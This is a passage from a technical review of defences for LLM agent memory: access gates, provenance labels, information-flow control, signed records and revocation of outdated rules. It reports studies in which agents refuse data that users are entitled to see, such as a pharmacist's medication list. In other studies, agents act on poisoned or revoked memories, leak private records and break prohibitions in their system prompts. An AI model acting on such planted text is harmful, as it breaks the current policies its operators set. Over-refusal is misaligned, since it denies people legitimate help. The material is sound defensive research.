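Adding access rules to retrieval cut the failures in the hospital by more than half, but the assistant also answered far fewer legitimate requests. In one case, a system with these rules refused to show a pharmacist the current medication list, which she was entitled to see. In the office, the same method reduced access failures without reducing the number of legitimate requests answered.

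The full history puts every secret in the prompt, but it also includes every message that grants or withdraws a permission, which may explain why it did so well in the hospital. According to *GateMem*, retrieving too few records often leaves out what the assistant needs to withhold information safely, as well as what it needs to answer. A gate can therefore cause a leak by removing a rule that restricts access.

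The histories are also short, at 223 messages of 23.5 tokens on average, or about 5,200 tokens. A company with years of messages couldn't rely on this method. Once protected text is in the prompt, the only safeguard against a leak is the model's refusal to reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 69.0% of the access tests when given the full office history.

### Choosing among relevant memories

A record can be true, current and the user's own, and still do harm. For example, a deployment assistant that remembers that a user hates waiting for checks might turn them off. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's everyday traits, such as impatience or a liking for minimal effort, and then had them choose settings for work tools, including validation checks, rollback and approval steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose badly in 22.9% of cases without memory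 and in 77.1–91.4% with it, depending on the memory system. The size of the general effect is uncertain, because the paper's introduction puts the average failure rate without memory at 5.1%, while its table implies 38.6%.

A relevance filter can't solve this problem, because the harmful memory is often the most relevant one. *What to Admit and How to Present* describes a user who has owned bitcoin since 2013. If he asks how to buy bitcoin, the memory suggests that he doesn't need the beginner's explanation. If he asks what he should invest in, the memory is still on topic, but it isn't evidence that bitcoin is a good investment. To distinguish these cases, the filter would have to account for how the model will use the memory.

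The paper therefore has a model read the question together with all the retrieved memories and label each memory with details such as whether it is a fact or a belief, whom it concerns and whether it is current. Ordinary code then uses the labels to select which memories to admit and for which use. One version labels whole records, while another first splits them, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a separate factual claim.

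The paper compared both versions with MemGate, the learned gate that Zhang and colleagues propose. MemGate is a small network that looks at the lists of numbers a similarity search compares, $q$ for the question and $v$ for the memory, and produces a mask $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in $v$. It then ranks the memories by

$$\text{sim}(q,\; v \odot g),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. Training teaches the mask to suppress whatever makes an unsuitable memory look similar to the question. The application still inserts the highest-ranked memories in full, so the mask changes their order and not their content. If few other memories are available, an unsuitable one can get in anyway, as with Shu's penalty.

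The table gives failure rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro on four tasks of 300 questions each. The MemGate column comes from the paper's own reimplementation.

| Failure | All retrieved memories | MemGate | Labelled whole | Split, then labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's belief distorts a factual answer | 45.2% | 45.5% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Preference applied outside its scope | 33.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
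| Stored claim overrides evidence | 91.7% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Suitable preference not used | 14.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |

The results on the factual questions support the argument against relevance filters. The clearest evidence comes from a further test in which each method admitted the same number of memories. The failure rate was 44.3% with the most relevant memories, 31.7% with memories picked at random and 23.3% with the split-and-label method. On the benchmark used during development, however, the split-and-label method showed no significant advantage in the same comparison.

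Labelling mostly reversed the harm caused by memory. The model answered 75.3% of the factual questions correctly with no memory, 56.2% with all the retrieved memories, and 75.9% with split and labelled memories. When a stored claim contradicted evidence in the prompt, every method that kept some memories still failed in more than 80% of cases, and only switching memory off brought the failure rate to zero.

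All three gates also made the model more likely to ignore a preference it should have used. The split-and-label version missed both parts of the target the team had set for it in advance. It improved overall by 8.8 points when the target was at least 10, and it lost 6 points of accuracy on the preference task when no task was supposed to lose more than 3.

### Presenting what the gate admits

An application that admits a doubtful memory can still try to limit the memory's influence through wording. *What to Admit and How to Present* compared two layouts of the same admitted text. One grouped memories under headings that stated what the model could use them for, and the other grouped them by type of information. Across nine comparisons, accuracy differed by at most 4 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The paper tested only two layouts, both with headings,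 so other kinds of presentation might matter more.

Controlling which memories reached the model had a clearer effect. In one experiment, the prompt specified how much influence each memory should have, but private or unrelated memories still leaked into 42.5% of answers. When the software also removed the lowest-scoring memories, leakage fell to 25.0% with the same model, instructions and annotations.

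The combined method did not help every model. With the two layouts, leakage fell from 44.0% to 14.5% and 18.0% for Qwen3.7-Max, and from 37.0% to about 22% for Kimi K2.6. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 64.0% to 70.0% and 69.0%, but the change was not significant. All the models received the same labels from the same gate, so the difference must come from how they used what the gate admitted. A developer who changes the executor therefore needs to test the gate again.

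### Authority that can only narrow

Ding and colleagues propose two rules to stop text from gaining authority as a system turns messages into records and summaries. The first, authority monotonicity, lets a record influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and the record's authority may narrow over time but never silently widen again. The second, scope non-expansion, applies the same restriction to the users, tasks and periods that a record covers.

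One can extend the rules to every copy. Write $A(r)$ for the set of actions that record $r$ may direct. A new record $d$ that a system derives from $r_1, \dots, r_n$ must then satisfy

$$A(d) \subseteq A(r_1) \cap \dots \cap A(r_n).$$

In the deployment example, the model is allowed to treat the two-reviewer rule as an instruction for production releases, but not a ticket comment. It can use a summary that draws on both only as information. The January rule does not come back into force because a dashboard repeats "required approvals: 1" or ten colleagues quote it. The head of engineering can still go back to one reviewer, because her announcement would be a new source rather than a copy of an old one.

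The strict rule would often remove too much. A genuine permission would lose its authority if the memory writer also cited a colleague's remark, as with source filtering in EAL-Bench. A record that merges permission to order lunches with permission to book travel would permit neither, because the two don't overlap. Storing each permission separately avoids both problems, much as splitting memories into units does. The software must also know what each record came from, and many stores don't keep that information.

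Ding and colleagues also propose quarantining every new record until it passes a check of its authority and source. They present these rules as requirements and have not shown how well a working agent performs under them. Few systems come close to meeting them, since only 72 of the 435 works in their survey deal with authority at all.

### Can a learned gate fail in the same way as the model?

A gate trained on examples can also encounter unfamiliar input, as injection detectors did when the subject or format of the text changed. MemGate was trained on 1,640 pairs of suitable and unsuitable memories written by GPT-4o-mini, none taken from the test benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on OpenClaw, a personal agent running GPT-4o-mini, MemGate reduced leakage between unrelated subjects from 27.0% to 3.5%. This suggests the gate generalises beyond its training examples, although the pairs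 came from broad categories of risk that may resemble those in the benchmarks.

In *What to Admit and How to Present*, the reimplemented gate made no difference on the factual questions. Distribution shift could explain this, but so could a difference between the original gate and the reimplementation. A direct test of distribution shift would train a gate on memories from one setting, such as personal chat, and measure its missed records and false exclusions in another, such as software releases.

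The labelling model in *What to Admit and How to Present* also had trouble with finer distinctions. The team wrote 180 pairs of questions in which a small change of situation changes what the model may do with a memory. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the method handled 35.6% of the pairs correctly, not significantly different from the 32.8% achieved with an equal number of memories chosen by relevance. The labeller had marked 56% of the units that needed restricting as ordinary context and denied only 8%. Some of these decisions may not be mistakes, because some of the reference labels may have been ambiguous.

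A fallible gate can still help if its mistakes differ from the executor's. Suppose the gate lets through 10% of false permissions and the executor, with no gate, would act on 10%. If the errors are independent, 1% lead to an action. If both fail on the same official-sounding wording, the figure could be as high as 10%, and the gate would add nothing. This is a real risk when both are language models that read the same text.

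MemGate has trouble with the January rule because it lacks information, not because the input is unfamiliar. It receives only the text of the question and the memory, in numerical form, so it is missing the same information as an executor given undated rules. A gate that reads the sender, date and status from the database has that information. Clever wording doesn't affect such a gate, but an incorrect field does. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the search by authenticated owner first, adding gates only where their fields are reliable, and reporting unresolved cases instead of assuming permission.

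## Provenance: tracking where text came from

A record's provenance includes its sender and date. A gate that checks these fields works only if software saved them correctly.

Suppose the deployment assistant reads a blog post in May that recommends skipping review for small payment fixes, and saves the advice as a note. The note's provenance record would include the source (a public web page), a date in May and a link to the page. It would also list the author as unknown and mark the text as reworded by the assistant.

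Provenance records can themselves be unreliable, so Wang and colleagues also examine, in their survey of agent records, how a system produced each record and what protects it from later changes. They found few systems that report protection against tampering. How the record was produced matters because misleading wording can fool a model that guesses the source from the text, but not software that records which channel the text arrived through.

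### How memory writers lose the source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tests whether memory writers keep the source of a claim. Its benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, has 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that can't settle the matter, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. The agent later faces a task that needs the claim, and should act on it only if the user stated it.

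The team tested seven models with each of seven sets of writing instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the writer stored at least some unauthorised claims in a form that implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims.

On average, writers left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored 8.2% with their limits intact. So about two thirds of the claims they kept gained authority. An LLM judge classified the claims, so the exact shares are uncertain.

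Telling writers to keep the particular claim raised the share of claims stored with too much authority from 21.6% to 55.8%. Writers had evidently avoided many of these errors before by leaving the claims out. When the instructions also asked for the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, the share fell to 9.9%, and writers kept about as many claims as before. Because the extra instruction removed more than four fifths of these errors, many of them seem to come from what developers ask the writer to record, although Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the underlying models.

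### Showing the source to a model

A system that has kept a claim's source can show it to the executor and rely on the executor to draw the right conclusion. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a single memory and the later task, and varied what accompanied the claim in the memory. The table shows how often the models took the action when the original source did not authorise it and when it did.

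| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The result in the first row was almost inevitable because the two versions of each memory were the same. The warning made models act less often in both cases but didn't help them tell the two apart. The label helped them do so, much more than a description of the source in ordinary words did.

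The 5.8% is an average across models that differed widely. With the label alone, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions, while none of the other six exceeded 1.7%. The label's protection depended on whether the model respected it, whereas a check in code would have stopped the action regardless of the model.

Showing the source worked even less well in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Two small models wrote memories that included readable remarks about where the information came from. Without any further check, attacks in the invented test cases succeeded 96.7% of the time with memories from Qwen2.5-3B and every time with memories from Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded no more often when the memories lacked these remarks. The two models were much older and smaller than those Zhan and colleagues tested, and remarks inside a memory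 are easier to overlook than a separate label.

### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control moves the decision from the model into ordinary code. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work on how data of different trust levels may combine. The steps below use the levels and rules of the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which Xu and colleagues propose.

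1. **Label each input.** Software assigns a trust level according to the channel the text came through. From lowest to highest, PPMF's levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. The blog post is external.
2. **Combine the labels.** A claim that derives from several sources gets the level of the least trusted one. If sources $o_1, \dots, o_n$ support a claim $q$, then
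$$\text{trust}(q) \le \min_i \text{trust}(o_i).$$
The assistant's note stays external even though the assistant wrote it in its own words. If the assistant merges the advice with something the engineer said about payment fixes, the merged claim is external too.
3. **Grade the action.** Reading information needs only external support, and navigating needs at least user history. Actions that change something outside the agent, spend money or alter passwords need support that the user has confirmed.
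4. **Find the support.** The assistant proposes to release the payment fix with the setting "review: skip". Software looks for the source of each value in the call and traces "skip" to the note.
5. **Check before acting.** The release needs confirmed support and the note is only external, so the software refuses or asks for confirmation. How convincing the note sounds makes no difference.

The assistant can still use the note for low-risk work, such as telling the engineer what the blog recommends. A recorded confirmation can lift the restriction, but only for that user, target and kind of action.

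The fourth step is the hardest to get right. Suppose the release tool has no review setting and takes only the number of the fix. The number came from the engineer, so every value in the call is trusted, even though the assistant is releasing the fix because of the blog post. PPMF would detect the blog post's influence only if the call listed the note among its supporting memories.

A stricter system could treat every action as external once the assistant has read the page. That would catch the release, but also block releases the assistant would have made anyway.

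### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 apply these ideas to agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

According to Zhan and colleagues, FIDES tracks how far the system may trust a piece of data (integrity) and who may see it (confidentiality). An integrity label could stop the blog post from changing a release, while a confidentiality label could stop the assistant from putting customer records into a public ticket.

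Xu and colleagues describe CaMeL as separating data from control. Text from a web page may supply a value for a step, but it may not decide which steps the agent takes. If the engineer's request leads to the plan "count the approvals, then release if there are two", the blog post cannot remove the count. A check on values alone would not prevent that.

The separation causes a problem when a document should determine the steps, as with the release checklist on the wiki. A strict system can't complete that task until someone vouches for the page, so its safety depends partly on how many such tasks it leaves undone.

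The main later criticism, from Louck, is that FIDES and CaMeL protect the path from prompt to action within one session, but not memory carried between sessions. If the assistant saves a note without its label, the blog post's advice can return weeks later as trusted text.

Louck's benchmark includes a rule meant to represent both systems, and attacks succeeded against it as often as with no defence. But the rule treats everything in memory as trusted, so this result was certain in advance and doesn't show how either system would perform if it stored its labels with each memory.

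### Carrying trust levels into memory

PPMF does store the labels with each memory. As in sleeper memory poisoning, the attacker controls text that the agent stores during one task and retrieves in another. The attacker can't change the trust levels, confirmation records or risk grades. The attack succeeds if the memory alone leads to a high-risk action that nobody authorised.

Xu and colleagues sketch a proof that under these conditions, external text cannot authorise a high-risk action by itself, because the memory writer can't raise a trust level and the check uses the lowest one. The proof also depends on the software correctly identifying which memories support the call.

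In 30 invented attacks with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the unprotected agent carried out the attacker's action 93.3% of the time. PPMF stopped all of these actions and allowed all 12 legitimate ones. Without reliable provenance, the same check also stopped every attack but blocked every legitimate action, so it needs the stored labels to be usable.

A larger test used 3,680 web pages from a benchmark for browser agents. Attacks still succeeded 68.9% and 60.9% of the time against two text filters, while PPMF again made no mistakes. The test's design almost guaranteed PPMF's perfect score, because the team paired every malicious page with an unconfirmed action and every harmless page with one the user had confirmed. A rule that checked only for confirmation would have scored just as well.

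Xu and colleagues also ran more informative tests, in which they damaged the labels. When 20% of the provenance information was missing, PPMF still allowed no unauthorised actions, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of the risk grades too low, 11.2% succeeded.

PPMF also depends on the search, because even a genuine confirmation from the user can't support an action unless the agent retrieves it. In a test with 20 irrelevant memories in the store, legitimate actions succeeded 79.4% of the time when the agent retrieved ten records and 99.0% when it retrieved twenty.

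### Requiring independent confirmation

Louck's system, TMA-NM, fixes the authority of each record when the agent stores it. Neither outside text nor anything derived from it can support a consequential action. Louck assumes that an attacker may control any outside text the agent might store, but can't forge the origin label, break the cryptography or control the channel through which a user authorises actions.

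TMA-NM targets three ways outside text can appear trustworthy: the agent may paraphrase it, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. The design keeps the text's trust level low in the first two cases and ignores untrusted copies in the third. For example, the assistant's note gains no authority if three more blogs recommend skipping review.

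A value from outside can still support an action, but only if at least two independent trusted sources back it or the user authorises that particular action. Sources count as independent only if separate organisations or departments run them and they don't draw on the same data. Each authorisation works once and covers a specific tool, value and amount.

Louck checked the rules with software that explores every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. Outside text could not trigger an action against the rules in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states. It could when Louck removed the origin labels or replaced them with judgements about content.

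A further check covers how each step preserves the safety condition, and Louck argues by hand that the reasoning extends to any number of records and sessions. These results concern the rules and don't show that a real application assigns the labels correctly or can identify which record a value came from.

In tests on eight models, disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM. The defence also worked with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites text when storing it, because the labels stayed outside the rewritten text. With Mem0, attacks succeeded in half of 96 cases without the defence and in none with it.

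The zero attack rate mostly confirms that the code follows its rules, so the effect on legitimate work is a better test. TMA-NM completed as many legitimate tasks as the undefended agent (95.9%), but only 77% when Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources. Without such confirmation, every legitimate action based on outside text needed a user's approval. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources exist in practice, so real users could face many more requests for approval than the tests suggest.

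The protection also fails if enough trusted sources are compromised. In Louck's tests, compromising one source let no attacks through, but compromising two independent ones let 67% through. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks, but the user had to give more approvals.

### Signing records

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) considers two kinds of attacker. One can write directly to the memory database, for example through a misconfigured server, but doesn't have the company's secret key. The other is an ordinary user who gets a limited number of false records stored by using the system normally.

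A server defends against the first attacker by signing every record with a code computed from the key, the text, the session and the time. The agent ignores records without a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker without the key has at most a $2^{-256}$ chance of forging a valid signature. In tests on 15 questions about company policy, attacks using unsigned false records succeeded 93–100% of the time without the defence and never with it.

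Signatures alone gave no protection against the second attacker, whose records still succeeded 93–100% of the time. The server signs whatever the agent saves, including the assistant's note about the blog post. A valid signature proves only that the record came through the official route, and its writer may have had no authority to set policy.

SMSR adds a second layer for this case. It retrieves $m$ records, of which $t$ are false, and has the model answer the question several times, each time with a random sample of $k$ records. A judge model marks each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict wins. The chance that a sample contains no false record is

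$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

With 20 records, one of them false, and samples of five, $p$ is 75%. The attacker needs a false record in at least three of five samples, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.25^{\,i}\, 0.75^{\,5-i} \approx 10.4\%.$$

Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% over 450 trials, below this limit. In a separate test where the agent itself wrote the false record during a conversation, the rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

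The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. The limit rises to 40.2% with two false records among the 20 and to 68.4% with three. A small store is vulnerable even to one false record; with 11 records, the limit is 41.5%, and Sharma measured 37.8%.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes. With three possible verdicts, the votes can split two, two and one, and the software might settle that tie in the attacker's favour. When the attacker reworded the false records, the measured rates were slightly above the stated limits in all three small-store tests (43.1% against a limit of 41.5% with one record), though within the margin of error.

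The judge must also be able to recognise a malicious answer. Each test question came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, but a company's own system would rarely have such answers. For example, if a company requires two reviewers for payment fixes, an answer saying that one is enough would look malicious only to a judge that already has that rule.

The sampling requires ten model calls per question instead of one, and in Sharma's tests it lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. The loss could be larger when only one record contains the answer. If the two-reviewer rule is one of 20 retrieved records, it appears in only a quarter of the samples, so most answers won't take it into account.

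### Labels that spread or disappear

Summaries are difficult for every system that tracks origin. A summary of a week's messages may draw on the head of engineering, several engineers and a web page, and the safe rule gives the whole summary the trust level of its least trusted source, the web page. Suppose 5% of messages come from outside and each summary covers 20 messages chosen at random. Then $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of the summaries will carry the lowest label. If the assistant later summarises those summaries, almost all of the new ones will carry it too.

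Zhan and colleagues tested this rule by giving each memory the most restrictive label of any source in the conversation. Models then took 5.1% of the unauthorised actions and 5.1% of the authorised ones. Nearly all of these came from GPT-5.4 mini, which often ignored labels, and the other six models took almost no actions.

Labelling each claim separately keeps more of the memory usable. In another test by Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max chose the message that mainly supported each stored memory, and software turned the role of that message's speaker into a label for the memory. The labels matched the reference for 98.7% of 4,453 memories and gave too much authority to 0.6%. With these labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while authorised actions went from 139 of 350 to 140.

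The result is good, but a model again chooses the message, so misleading wording could raise a record's label. Choosing one main message also works poorly when a claim has two essential sources. Zhan and colleagues had picked an executor that follows labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the labels might work less well with another model.

Another method, by Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), limits the spread by passing on labels only from inputs that it estimates influenced the output, as Zhan and colleagues describe it. If the web page made no difference to a summary, the summary keeps its higher level. But if the method misses a real influence, untrusted text gets a higher level than it should.

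### What a correct label leaves open

Many of these labels are also coarse. AuthMem-Bench treats anything the user states as authorised, and TMA-NM lets records from users support actions. The label "user" would be correct for the engineer who missed the March announcement, but she can't change the rule. The system needs to track who she is and what she may decide, as well as which channel her message came through.

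A source's authority also depends on what it is used for. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a calendar, which can show that a time is free but not that the user wants to book it. Similarly, the company's approval system is the best evidence that the payment fix has one approval, but it doesn't determine whether one is enough.

Cerruti and colleagues note that origin checks such as PPMF's don't detect when a correctly attributed permission has the wrong scope or time period. For example, a rule that has lost its "test servers only" limit still has the correct author and date, so an origin check would let the assistant apply it to production servers.

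The January rule would also pass all these checks, because it came from the head of engineering. Shen and colleagues raise this objection against SMSR and TMA-NM.

Parts of some designs could help. SMSR signs the time of writing but checks only that nobody altered it. TMA-NM's authorisations expire after one use, which suits a single payment but not a standing rule about releases. Xu and colleagues allow confirmations to have an expiry date, but their experiments used only a yes or no.

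Sharma recommends changing the signing key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every record signed with the old key. If the company had changed its key in April, the assistant would have lost both the one-reviewer rule and the two-reviewer rule.

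## Revocation: withdrawing text and what was derived from it

To stop the assistant from applying the January rule in June, the software has to record that the head of engineering withdrew it in March and act on that record whenever it reads the rule.

A memory store can delete the old rule, overwrite it with the new one, or keep it and mark it as invalid, which is called soft revocation. Deletion gives the strongest protection for the release decision, since no search can return a deleted record. But the agent can't tell an auditor which rule applied in February, and nobody can restore the rule if the software misread a message and deleted the wrong one. Overwriting loses the same history. Soft revocation keeps it, but the mark protects the agent only if software checks it. Shen and colleagues use the term "retrieval-time validity" for the missing check of whether a record is still current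 when the agent reads it.

### Testing five memory systems

Shen and colleagues tested Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine), Mem0, LangMem and cognee in nine scenarios. Each scenario pairs a revoked text that permits a harmful action with a current policy that forbids it. The scenarios cover topics such as the number of reviewers for a deployment, exporting personal data, deleting backups and waiving a login check. The revoked text is a policy in eight scenarios and a stored instruction to grant access in the ninth.

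The team filled the stores in two ways. With direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed it. With indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text saying that one policy replaces the other, and the system had to infer what to revoke. They then queried the store with an everyday question and gave the results to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models from six companies made each choice ten times.

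| System | After direct insertion | After indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returns the revoked record | Marks the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0, default settings | Withholds the revoked record | Marks it in none |
| Mem0, filter switched off | Returns the revoked record | Marks it in none |
| LangMem | Keeps no old record | Marks it in none |
| cognee | Keeps no old record | Marks it in none |
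| Zep | Doesn't support direct insertion | Marks it in 6 of 9, but hides the mark |

Revocation failed in three ways. Mem0, LangMem and cognee never recorded a revocation they had to infer from text, so they stored both policies as current. Zep marked the record as revoked but didn't return the mark, so applications couldn't filter on it. Graphiti made the mark visible, but its default search still returned the revoked record.

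Mem0 behaved like Graphiti only after the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. With the filter on, Mem0 withheld every record marked as revoked, and no agent took an unsafe action after direct insertion. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default. The paper's conclusion that no system enforces revocation in every case fits the data better.

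### Exposure and response

An unsafe action needs a store that returns the revoked record and an agent that acts on it. Write $E$ for the exposure and $U$ for the unsafe action. Then

$$P(U) = P(E) \times P(U \mid E).$$

The equation leaves out agents that choose the unsafe action without having seen the revoked text. This seems justified, because none did so in 2,430 trials with clean contexts.

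Graphiti and the altered Mem0 returned the revoked record in every combination of scenario and model, and always ranked it first. $P(E)$ was therefore 1, and the unsafe-action rate depended only on how the models responded. The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%, with little difference between the two systems (44.2% and 42.1%). The table shows the results with defences added.

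| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Warning in the prompt to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter that blocks actions in conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter that excludes revoked records | 0% |

The filter on actions had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the revoked texts to help it decide what to block.

The warning achieved little because the prompt included neither the date nor the revocation mark, so a model told to disregard superseded facts could not identify the superseded policy. Of the 699 unsafe actions, 583 occurred in the four scenarios where nothing in the prompt favoured either text, so most of these failures come from missing information rather than poor generalisation. The rate of unsafe actions was 81.0% in those four scenarios and 77.8% in the scenario about reviewers.

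Even without dates, one might expect a rate nearer 50%, or lower if the model is cautious when two policies conflict. The revoked policies tended to be worded more absolutely, and they always came first in the results. Either could have made the model more likely to follow them, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

The other 116 unsafe actions are failures of the models, because the system prompt explicitly prohibited the action. Backup deletion accounts for 83 of them. In that scenario, the prohibition allowed an exception with written approval, and the revoked text included a claim that it took precedence. Either might explain the high rate. In the other four scenarios with a prohibition, agents took the unsafe action in 4.6% of trials.

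Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. They didn't rise or fall with the models' general capability. The researchers wrote all nine scenarios themselves, so 43.1% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break current policy.

### A guard between the store and the agent

A store-level filter works only if there is a visible mark to filter on and the application applies the filter to every search. For other cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard that inspects search results before the agent receives them.

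The guard removes any record with a visible revocation mark. It then looks for pairs of records that share many of their words but contain opposite terms, different numbers or a negation in only one of them. If the dates show which record is older, the guard withholds that one and reports why. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict. It stops withholding records for conflicts once 60% of the results have been removed, because so many apparent conflicts would suggest a fault in the test.

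When dates were missing, an early version of the guard treated the search results as if they were in chronological order. They were ranked by relevance, so on a store without dates the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one. The unsafe-action rate rose from 0% to 100%.

After direct insertion, the final version matched the store-level filter, as expected, because both read the same mark. Indirect insertion is a better test of the guard's own method. With Mem0, there were no unsafe actions with the guard in either configuration, compared with 5 and 24 out of 810 with the store-level filter. With Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810, because Zep splits a policy into several records and revokes only some of them. Unsafe actions rose slightly with the guard on Graphiti (from 81 to 83) and cognee (from 44 to 53).

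After indirect insertion, the guard also wrongly withheld 22 of the 132 current records that the six configurations returned. If it had withheld the two-reviewer rule, the deployment assistant might have approved the payment fix as a result.

### Keeping a ledger of validity periods

A store can also resolve the conflict when the new rule arrives. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes his memory system, MemStrata. It converts simple statements into a subject, a relation and a value, and keeps them in a ledger like this one.

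| Subject | Relation | Value | Valid from | Valid to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production releases | Reviewers required | 1 | January | March |
| Production releases | Reviewers required | 2 | March | |

When a statement arrives, the software looks for an active record with the same subject and relation. If the value is different, the software closes the old record's validity period and links the old record to the new one. Later searches cover only active records, so the January rule can't reach the assistant. The rule remains in the ledger for questions about the past, though MemStrata doesn't yet answer them.

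The rule avoids similarity scores because no threshold can reliably separate an update from a restatement. In Yadav's sample, statements that contradicted a stored fact had an average similarity of 0.812 to it, and statements that restated it had 0.800. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

The main tests used four sets of 20 to 30 changes to things such as function names and settings. A seven-billion-parameter model gave the old value in 15–40% of cases with ordinary retrieval when it had to answer, and in 0–3% with MemStrata. When Yadav removed the replacement rule, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as with ordinary retrieval.

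The test was unfair to ordinary retrieval, because the two versions of each sentence differed only in the changed value and nothing showed which came later. A simpler remedy than the ledger is to sort the best matches by date. *StaleBench* (2026) describes this as an easy fix, and reports that similarity search returned the outdated version of real facts 53.0% of the time. None of the eight set-ups that Yadav compared used date sorting alone, so his results don't show how much the ledger improves on it.

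MemStrata also depends on extracting the subject, relation and value correctly. Extraction worked well enough to replace about 97% of the old facts in these simple sentences, but it fell to about 44% on messier text. MemStrata would also miss the announcement of Priya's farewell lunch, which shares no subject or relation with the record that she signs off payment releases.

Neither MemStrata nor the guard checks who wrote the newer statement, so the mistaken message from the engineer who missed the March announcement would replace the two-reviewer rule. A system that revokes records automatically has to check who is allowed to replace them.

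### Notes and summaries that outlive the rule

By March, the assistant may have written a summary of the January rule, a release plan that follows it, and a note about a release with one approval. Marking the original record leaves all of these in place.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of such notes on Graphiti. They saved agents' unsafe decisions as ordinary records, then gave new agents related tasks with the store-level filter on. The new agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third, although the same filter had previously prevented every unsafe action. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for adding text, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. That process kept 43 of 358 notes and marked 21 of those as superseded. An application that deliberately logs every decision therefore runs a much larger risk.

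A reviewing agent is a poor safeguard if it uses the same store. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, a reviewer with its own question also chose it in 96.3% of runs, or 81.7% if the first agent left no note. Much of this agreement is to be expected because both agents read the same two undated policies. Applying the filter to every agent's searches prevented all the unsafe choices.

To find the affected records, a system needs links from each record to those derived from it. *PACMI* follows these links and gives each record one of four states. When new evidence replaces a record, that record becomes "superseded", claims it supported become "needs verification", decisions that used those claims become "historical only", and everything else stays "active". Programs called truth maintenance systems have used recorded dependencies to withdraw conclusions since the 1970s. The "historical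 only" state suits a lapsed rule, because a plan that followed the January rule in February was correct at the time.

For questions about the present, PACMI only lowers the rank of outdated records, which has the same weakness as Shu's penalty. Its benchmark also supplies the dependency links, which a real system would have to record or infer. Without the step that follows these links, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, but the difference was not statistically significant.

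Some consequences lie outside memory. *MemTX* (2026) revokes false beliefs, quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them, and reverses tool actions where possible. It can only log an irreversible action, such as a refund that someone has already spent. It also can't repair anything whose origin the system never recorded.

### Selective revocation and replay

Deleting every affected record would also discard correct information stored in the same note as the bad text. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* proposes rebuilding those records without the bad source.

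Suppose the deployment assistant's memory contains three records made from three sources.

| Record | Made from |
|---|---|
| Note A: skip review for small payment fixes; the payments team releases on Tuesdays | Blog post, engineer's message about Tuesdays |
| Note B: a rollback takes ten minutes | Engineer's message about rollbacks |
| Weekly summary | Note A, note B |

Someone then discovers that the blog post is malicious. The algorithm works as follows.

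1. Start from the blog post and follow the links forward. They lead to note A and from there to the weekly summary, but not to note B.
2. Revoke note A and the summary.
3. Repeat the model call that wrote note A, but leave out the blog post. The new note says only that the payments team releases on Tuesdays.
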